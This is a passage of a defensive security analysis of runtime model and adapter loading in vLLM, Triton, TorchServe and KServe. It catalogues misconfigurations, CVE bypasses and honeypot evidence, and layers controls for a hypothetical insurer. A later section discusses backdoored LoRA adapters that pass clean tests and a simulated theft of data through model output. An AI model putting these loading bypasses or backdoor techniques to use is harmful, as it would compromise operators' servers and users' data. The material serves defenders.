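The *LoRA Hot Swapping Guide* from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, has readers turn on the switch that allows runtime adapter loading, start vLLM without an API key, and then load and unload an adapter. It gives no security warning. Swapping adapters on a running server requires the switch, but the guide introduces it as the way to serve up to four adapters at a time. It doesn't mention that a reader with four fixed adapters could leave the switch off and list them at startup with `--lora-modules`.

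Amazon's SageMaker leaves the riskier arrangement off by default. According to AWS's *Model deployment with Triton Inference Server*, an endpoint serves a single model, named by the operator in an environment variable, unless the operator turns on multi-model mode. A prediction request can then name another archive and cause the container to load it. AWS does not say which Triton control mode the container uses in either case. An auditor should also check `SAGEMAKER_TRITON_ADDITIONAL_ARGS`, a variable that adds options to Triton's launch command and might therefore change the control mode.

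KServe's TrainedModel resource and ModelMesh also depend on servers that accept load requests. In all these cases the operator has chosen a feature with a known drawback, so it would be unfair to call any of them a misconfiguration. The mistake, if there is one, is leaving the load endpoint open to people who don't need it.

### When it doesn't

In an older edition of KServe's manual, *Deploy a PyTorch Model with TorchServe InferenceService* includes a sample TorchServe configuration file that puts the prediction and management APIs at the same address, port 8085 on every network interface. A firewall rule that lets a program request predictions therefore also lets it manage models.

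The example does not need this. It serves one model that recognises handwritten digits, which TorchServe loads at startup. A KServe component receives prediction requests and passes them to TorchServe through a local connection, so an address that accepts only local connections should have been enough. The file also has no `allowed_urls` line, so on TorchServe versions before 0.11.1, any program that could reach the port could send a request to load a model from any URL.

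Later versions disable registration and require a token by default, which protects a server even if it uses this file. But the file also contains `enable_envvars_config=true`, which KServe needs to set the request format. That line also lets an environment variable turn registration back on or tokens off.

Other projects were vulnerable because they used TorchServe, even though they had written no such file. Katz and colleagues list KServe, Kubeflow and MLflow among them, and they also found the exposed management API in Amazon's and Google's ready-made containers. Many of the people affected may not have known they were running TorchServe.

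Triton's quick start has a similar problem. In its README for release 26.04, NVIDIA gives a launch command with these options:

`--net=host` and `--model-control-mode explicit --load-model densenet_onnx`

The example loads one image model and uses it to identify a photograph of a coffee mug. It never sends a load request. Explicit mode lets the command select one model from a folder of examples, but a folder containing only that model would work in the default mode, `none`. With `--net=host`, the container shares its host machine's network interfaces, so Triton's ports open on the host. Publishing them only to the local address should also work, since the example client runs on the same machine.

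The README's launch command sets no secret for load requests, doesn't specify a non-root user, and mounts the model repository as writable. This hardly matters on a laptop behind a home router, but on a rented cloud machine with a loose firewall, a stranger could send Triton a Python model and run code as root inside the container. The README links to NVIDIA's security guide, but newcomers will reach the command first.

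### How common is the LoRA switch in production?

The only published statement about this comes from Red Hat, which writes that the variable "isn't unusual to find in production configurations" that teams copied or promoted from development without review. Red Hat gives no count, sample or example.

The remark is plausible. Red Hat supports many companies' clusters, so it is well placed to notice, and guides like Unsloth's show how the line gets into a configuration. But Red Hat also sells the products that its article recommends for finding and blocking the variable, so it has a reason to present the problem as common. The phrase "isn't unusual" is also imprecise and could mean 2% of deployments or 40%.

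The article includes a sample policy for Red Hat's tools that reports every managed cluster with the variable in a ServingRuntime, the KServe resource that defines how to start a model server. An organisation could run it to estimate its own rate. The policy would miss cases where a user set the variable in an InferenceService, which it doesn't inspect. It would also count servers where somebody had explicitly turned the switch off, because it matches the variable's name but not its value, and servers without `--enable-lora`, where the variable does nothing.

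### Have attackers used these flaws?

Attackers have had working tools for exploiting ShellTorch, including Rapid7's Metasploit module, since soon after its disclosure. The CVE Program's *TorchServe Server-Side Request Forgery* (2023) contains a September 2024 assessment by the US agency CISA, which lists the exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept). This means that exploit code was public but CISA knew of no attacks. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control of a server.

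The ShellTorch record shows no entry in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA had also recorded no exploitation of Triton's log-file flaw or command injection flaw when it assessed them. These assessments date from 2024 and 2025, so an operator who needs a current answer would need to check the catalogue.

There is one later sign that attackers did use ShellTorch. According to Exploit Intel, the security company VulnCheck added it to its list of exploited flaws on 26 November 2025, more than a year after CISA's assessment. The entry gives only the date, not who was attacked or whether any attack succeeded. Exploit Intel also gives an EPSS estimate of 91% for exploitation within 30 days, compared with 0.6% for Triton's command injection flaw. EPSS predicts attempts, which take little effort when a flaw has a ready-made scanning template.

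The best direct evidence of attempts to misuse a loading function comes from Ollama honeypots, decoy servers that record the requests they receive. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, the sender asked Ollama to pull a model from an address the sender controlled, to see whether the server would contact it. TorchServe's open allowlist also permitted this technique, called server-side request forgery.

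The total of 91,403 sessions is far too high as a measure of this kind of abuse, because 80,469 of them came from a separate campaign that looked for misconfigured proxies to commercial language models and pulled no models. The other sessions, fewer than 11,000, include some attacks on an unrelated text-message service. GreyNoise thinks the people behind the requests to pull models were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they used a standard testing service to record the replies.

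Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes a few dozen similar requests from three addresses in March and April 2026. Zenity Labs is more suspicious of the senders than GreyNoise is, because other security services had flagged the addresses as malicious and one was an exit point of the anonymity network Tor. Neither is strong evidence, since many people share a Tor exit and such services also flag researchers' scanners. Despite the title, Zenity Labs concludes that this was reconnaissance and "not yet exploitation". Neither company reports that anyone delivered a malicious model.

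No comparable reports seem to exist for vLLM's adapter endpoints, Triton's load API or KServe, but this is weak reassurance. A honeypot that imitates Ollama will not record an attack designed for Triton, and an attacker inside a company's network would never touch a public honeypot.

### The documented failures by kind

The table below sorts the documented failures into the four kinds. It leaves out flaws in the loading functions, such as the two path traversals in KServe's agent, because those are not control failures.

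Advisories list known flaws but don't show how many deployments are affected. A bypass with a score of 9.8 may affect no servers if nobody runs the vulnerable combination of settings, while an open default may affect thousands. The servers also can't be ranked by their number of rows. vLLM has the most bypasses, but it is under active development and has had an outside security audit, and researchers find more flaws where they look harder. TorchServe's list may stay short because its maintainers have stopped fixing flaws.

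| Kind | Software | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Open default | TorchServe | The URL allowlist accepts every address (CVE-2023-43654) |
| Open default | TorchServe | The gRPC management port was open on every interface before 0.11.0 (CVE-2024-35199) |
| Open default | Triton | `poll` was the default control mode in version 1.13.0 |
| Open default | Triton in Docker | The model repository is writable unless the operator adds `ro` |
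| Misconfiguration | TorchServe | The shipped configuration file opened the management API to every interface |
| Misconfiguration | TorchServe | The manual's example pattern admits any bucket on Amazon's S3 host |
| Misconfiguration | KServe | The sample TorchServe file puts the management API on the prediction port |
| Misconfiguration | Triton | The quick start combines `explicit` mode with host networking and no secret |
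| Misconfiguration | vLLM | Teams carry the LoRA switch from development into production (reported without a count) |
| Bypass | TorchServe | A path containing ".." gets a forbidden file into the model store (CVE-2024-35198) |
| Bypass | Triton | Callers avoid authentication through another channel (CVE-2026-24206, CVE-2026-24207, CVE-2026-47481) |
| Bypass | vLLM | A malformed Host header skips the API key check (CVE-2026-48746) |
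| Bypass | vLLM | Response times reveal the API key (CVE-2025-59425) |
| Bypass | vLLM | Model code runs with `trust_remote_code` off (CVE-2025-66448, CVE-2026-22807, CVE-2026-27893) |
| Bypass | vLLM | Optimised Python drops the check on activation functions (CVE-2026-41523) |
| Bypass | vLLM | A pinned revision does not cover every file (CVE-2026-47155) |
| Uncovered route | TorchServe | Registration by file name skips the allowlist |
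| Uncovered route | Triton | A load request can carry its own model files past a read-only repository |
| Uncovered route | Triton | Shared-memory requests can lead to a takeover in any control mode (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320, CVE-2025-23334) |
| Uncovered route | Triton | Log settings let callers write to files in any control mode (CVE-2024-0087) |
| Uncovered route | vLLM | With a resolver plugin, an ordinary prompt loads an adapter even if a proxy blocks the load endpoint |
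| Uncovered route | vLLM | Development mode adds endpoints that change the base model without an API key |
| Uncovered route | KServe | Models added through a TrainedModel apparently skip a custom storage initializer's checks |

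## How can an operator combine these controls?

The right combination depends mainly on whether the served models must ever change without a restart. A hypothetical insurance company might use Triton to sort scanned claims and vLLM to draft letters. Its vLLM server applies a different LoRA adapter for each department.

### Models and adapters fixed at startup

Suppose the company updates its models about once a month. It can leave runtime loading off and restart the servers for each update.

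| Purpose | Triton | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse runtime changes | `--model-control-mode=none` | `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` unset |
| Choose what loads | A repository that holds only approved models | A local path for the base model; `--enable-lora` with `--lora-modules` for the adapters |
| Protect the files | Read-only mount; `--user triton-server` | Read-only mounts; a private cache for each server |
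| Close unused routes | `--allow-sagemaker=false`, `--allow-vertex-ai=false`, and `--allow-grpc=false` if clients use only HTTP | `VLLM_PLUGINS=""`; `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` and `--grpc-port` unset |
| Limit callers | A secret for `shared-memory`, `logging` and the other administrative groups | `--api-key`, with a proxy in front |

According to vLLM, it loads every available plugin if `VLLM_PLUGINS` is unset and none if the variable is set to an empty string. If a server needs a plugin to support its hardware, the operator has to list that plugin in the variable instead of leaving it empty.

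A firewall should block every incoming port except the API's. vLLM uses a PyTorch component for communication between processes, and the project warns that this component can listen on every network interface even when the whole server runs on one machine.

The company lists its adapters in the launch command:

`--lora-modules claims=/adapters/claims-v3 legal=/adapters/legal-v7`

Because the adapters are in local folders, vLLM has nothing to download at startup, so the company can also block the server's outbound connections.

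To update the claims adapter, an engineer puts the new files in `/adapters/claims-v4`, changes the path in the deployment file and asks a colleague to approve the change. Kubernetes then replaces the servers one at a time. Nobody overwrites `claims-v3`, so an unplanned restart can't load a half-finished update, and the team can return to the old version by restoring the old path.

Triton in `none` mode loads everything in its repository, so the company makes a new repository folder and changes the mount for each release, even for a small edit to one model's configuration. NVIDIA recommends keeping `--strict-readiness` on, which is the default, so that Triton reports that it is ready only when all the selected models have loaded. Kubernetes can use that report to keep sending requests to the old server until the new one is ready.

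These updates are slow. If the company has eight vLLM servers and each takes six minutes to start, replacing them one by one takes 48 minutes. The company also needs a spare GPU for the new server, or has to run with one server fewer during the update. Withdrawing a harmful adapter takes just as long, although the applications can stop requesting it sooner.

With fixed adapters, the company can also waste memory by setting `--max-lora-rank` much higher than needed, according to vLLM. An adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank, so if the company sets the limit to 256 when its largest adapter has rank 64, vLLM may reserve four times the space it needs for each adapter on the GPU.

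### Adapters that change while the server runs

Now suppose the company gives each corporate client an adapter and adds several adapters a day. It turns on the runtime LoRA switch, so it has to replace the protection it had when the switch was off.

It first puts a reverse proxy in front of vLLM. vLLM advises operators to list the endpoints that users need and block all others. In nginx, the central rules could be:

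```nginx
location = /v1/chat/completions {
    proxy_pass http://vllm:8000/v1/chat/completions;
}
location / {
    return 404;
}
```

The equals sign requires an exact match, and the second address is fixed, so an oddly written path can't mean one thing to nginx and another to vLLM. A list of blocked paths would be weaker because it would admit any spelling, or any new endpoint, that its writer had not thought of. (The example omits encryption and the check of the caller's credential.)

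Every API key that vLLM accepts gives the same access, so the company has to separate users from administrators outside vLLM. Users present their own credentials to the proxy, which attaches vLLM's key to the requests it forwards. A small loading service also holds the key and accepts a different credential, which only the deployment pipeline has.

The pipeline sends the loading service the name of an approved adapter, not a path. The service looks up the name, builds a path inside `/adapters` and sends the load request to vLLM. The lookup is necessary because vLLM accepts any path. A separate publishing job writes to `/adapters`, which vLLM mounts read-only.

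A simpler design replaces the loading service with vLLM's filesystem resolver. The proxy blocks both adapter endpoints, and vLLM loads an adapter from the fixed directory the first time a user requests it. This design suits a company whose users may all use every adapter. The insurer's clients should not be able to use each other's adapters, so its proxy would also need to check the `model` field of each request.

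The directory layout in vLLM's resolver manual includes a weights file called `adapter_model.bin`, the usual name for a pickle-based file. The publishing job should accept only safetensors.

Finally, the company blocks outbound connections from the vLLM pod. Kubernetes allows them all by default, and a network policy restricts them only if it lists `Egress` as a type, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. Such a policy covers every container in the pod, including init containers, so on KServe it would also stop the storage initializer from downloading the model. The company could instead have a separate job copy the model to a storage volume before the server starts, or deliver the model as a container image.

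A Triton server that has to load models at runtime needs much the same arrangement. It should run in `explicit` mode and require a secret for the `model-repository` group on both HTTP and gRPC. Its loading service should send only a model name, because a Triton load request can also carry files and a configuration.

### One unauthorised load request

An intruder takes over the insurer's customer chat application, which holds a valid credential for sending prompts. The intruder then asks vLLM to replace the claims adapter with one from a public Hugging Face repository.

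The proxy stops this request, because the load endpoint is not on its list. The table shows what happens as successive layers fail.

| Layer | Effect on the request | If this layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's list of endpoints | Returns error 404 | An engineer has replaced the exact path with a rule for everything under `/v1`, so the proxy forwards the request |
| vLLM's API key | None, because the proxy has attached the key | Not applicable |
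| Outbound limits | vLLM can't download the adapter, so the load fails | vLLM loads the intruder's adapter |
| Monitoring of `/v1/models` | The adapter's location has changed, which triggers an alert | Users receive answers from the intruder's adapter until somebody notices |

The second row shows a weakness of this design. Attaching the key at the proxy keeps it away from users, but the key then gives no protection if the proxy's rules are wrong.

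The intruder could also try to connect to vLLM directly. A network policy that admits only the proxy and the loading service would stop this. Without that policy, the next barrier would be the API key, which is reliable only from version 0.22.0 because of an earlier flaw that let callers skip it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) includes a June 2026 assessment by the US agency CISA, which recorded public exploit code for the flaw and judged that attackers could automate the attack. A proxy that rejects malformed Host headers also blocks the attack, but OSTIF advises operators to test this separately if the proxy accepts HTTP/3.

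Only the proxy's list prevents two attacks that the outbound limits allow. If the list fails, the intruder could unload adapters to disrupt the service, or load the legal adapter under the claims adapter's name, because both files are already in the approved directory.

Outbound limits on vLLM would not stop the kind of data theft that Red Hat simulated either, because in a real deployment the chat application, not vLLM, would send the email requested in the model's output. The insurer therefore also has to limit where the chat application can send data.

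### Why a network policy can't single out load requests

Red Hat includes a sample Kubernetes NetworkPolicy that restricts who can connect to vLLM's port 8000. Its checklist describes the control as "restricting POST requests", which a NetworkPolicy can't do. A NetworkPolicy filters connections by address and port, and the client sends the HTTP request, with its method (`POST`) and path, only after Kubernetes has allowed the connection.

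Prompts and load requests to vLLM are both `POST` requests on the same port, so only a rule that checks the path can separate them. The Kubernetes documentation refers operators to proxies and similar tools for such rules. TorchServe and NVIDIA's Dynamo put model or adapter management on its own port, so a NetworkPolicy can separate it from prompts.

Red Hat also states that its policy denies access to any compromised sidecar (a helper container in the same pod) and to developers who use `kubectl port-forward`, a command that opens a private tunnel to a pod. The first claim conflicts with how Kubernetes works, and the second is doubtful. A NetworkPolicy can't block the local connection that containers in a pod share. It also can't block connections from the machine the pod runs on, which is where the tunnel normally enters. To stop tunnels, an operator can withhold the Kubernetes permission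 for port forwarding or block it with the admission controller in Red Hat's security product.

The sample policy covers only incoming connections, although the article says the network policy also blocks the route stolen data would take out. An operator who copies the sample needs to add outbound rules. The cluster's network software must also support network policies. Otherwise, Kubernetes accepts the policy but nothing enforces it.

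### Would Red Hat's cluster policies find the switch?

Red Hat proposes three automated checks for `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. A build policy checks for it in the Dockerfile, the file that defines how to build a container image. A deployment policy rejects workloads that set it, and an audit policy searches for it in every cluster the company manages.

The table compares what each one covers. It is based on the sample policies and Red Hat's *Using policies to provide security*, the manual for the product that runs the first two.

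| Where somebody sets the variable | Build policy | Deployment policy | Cluster audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ENV` line in the Dockerfile | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Directly in a ServingRuntime | Missed | Found | Found |
| Directly in an InferenceService | Missed | Found | Missed |
| In a ServingRuntime that takes this one value from a ConfigMap | Missed | Missed as written | Found |
| In a ConfigMap that the pod imports whole | Missed | Missed | Missed |
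| In a start script copied into the image | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Red Hat's deployment policy looks for the variable's name with any non-empty value, but the product can check values only when they appear directly in the workload's definition. The policy therefore misses variables whose values come from a secret or a ConfigMap, which is a Kubernetes object that stores settings separately from the workloads that use them. The operator can catch these cases with another rule that matches the name alone when the value comes from either source.

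Such rules don't help when a pod imports a whole ConfigMap, because the variable's name doesn't appear in the pod's definition. Importing a whole ConfigMap is a common convenience, and Kyverno, another policy tool for Kubernetes, publishes a sample policy that automatically adds one to every container. A Kubernetes proposal would also let containers fill their environment variables from a file, so operators would have to check that file too.

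The build policy works only if the build pipeline runs Red Hat's command-line tool and stops on an error. It doesn't check an image that an engineer builds on a laptop or downloads from another company. Operators can apply the same Dockerfile rule at deployment, which would cover those images too.

The deployment policy has further gaps:

- The sample applies only to namespaces with a particular OpenShift AI label, so it ignores a vLLM server that somebody starts elsewhere.
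- Servers that are already running are not affected until a Kubernetes event triggers a check or an administrator selects "Reassess All".
- If the admission controller is unavailable, a fallback reduces the workload to zero pods, but only once. Somebody can then scale it up again.
- The manual says the product can't enforce policies on patch operations, including `kubectl set`, which can change an environment variable. Kubernetes normally presents a patch to admission controllers as an update, so the manual may be wrong here. Operators should test it.

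The deployment policy can also reject a safe server because it blocks any non-empty value, including `0`, which turns the switch off. Red Hat's checklist accepts `0`.

These checks are still useful because they catch the ordinary mistake of copying a line from a development file. To find the other cases, an operator can test the running server. A GET request to `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, sent with the API key, should return a 404 error if the switch is off and a 405 error if it is on, no matter how someone set the variable.

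### What digests and signatures establish

A file's digest, usually calculated with SHA-256, changes if even one byte of the file changes. If the insurer records an approved adapter's digest and checks it before loading, an intruder who replaces the file in storage can't get the replacement loaded.

The insurer needs a way to make that comparison, and vLLM's manual describes no digest check for adapters. Red Hat's sample configuration describes the path `/mnt/adapters/approved-v1.2.3` as "digest-pinned", but the path is an ordinary folder name, and the files in the folder could change. The insurer could package each adapter in a container image and refer to the image by digest, or have the publishing job calculate the digest before it copies the files into `/adapters`.

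A signature also shows who approved a file. The approver signs the file's digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An adapter's signature remains valid after the company withdraws the adapter, so the publishing job should check both the signature and a list of current digests.

Red Hat's security product can reject container images without a valid signature, but this rule doesn't cover loose adapter files in a storage bucket.

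Neither method shows that an adapter behaves safely. Lelle's poisoned security filter matched a clean one on the ordinary test set, so a careful reviewer could have signed it in good faith. Every server that checked its digest would then have accepted the poisoned file. Red Hat recommends testing adapters before approval, using confidential-looking text and prompts that should not lead to a tool call. These tests could catch a backdoor like the one in Red Hat's demonstration, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never use it. After an incident, signatures show who approved the adapter and, if the company also records the training data, what else may be affected.

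### Servers used for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program may replace an adapter every few minutes. Restarting vLLM each time could take longer than the training step, and no person could review every version. The training program could sign its adapters automatically, but the signature would prove only which program produced them.

Such servers need the runtime switch, and so do platforms like AIBrix, which can't add adapters without it. A company-wide ban therefore has to exempt both. In Red Hat's product, administrators can exclude namespaces by name or name pattern but not by label, so giving all training namespaces a common prefix makes them easier to exclude.

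The exempt servers should have their own network, with no customer traffic and no route to production storage. When training ends, the company can test the final adapter, sign it, record its digest and add it to the production servers, as it would with any other new file.
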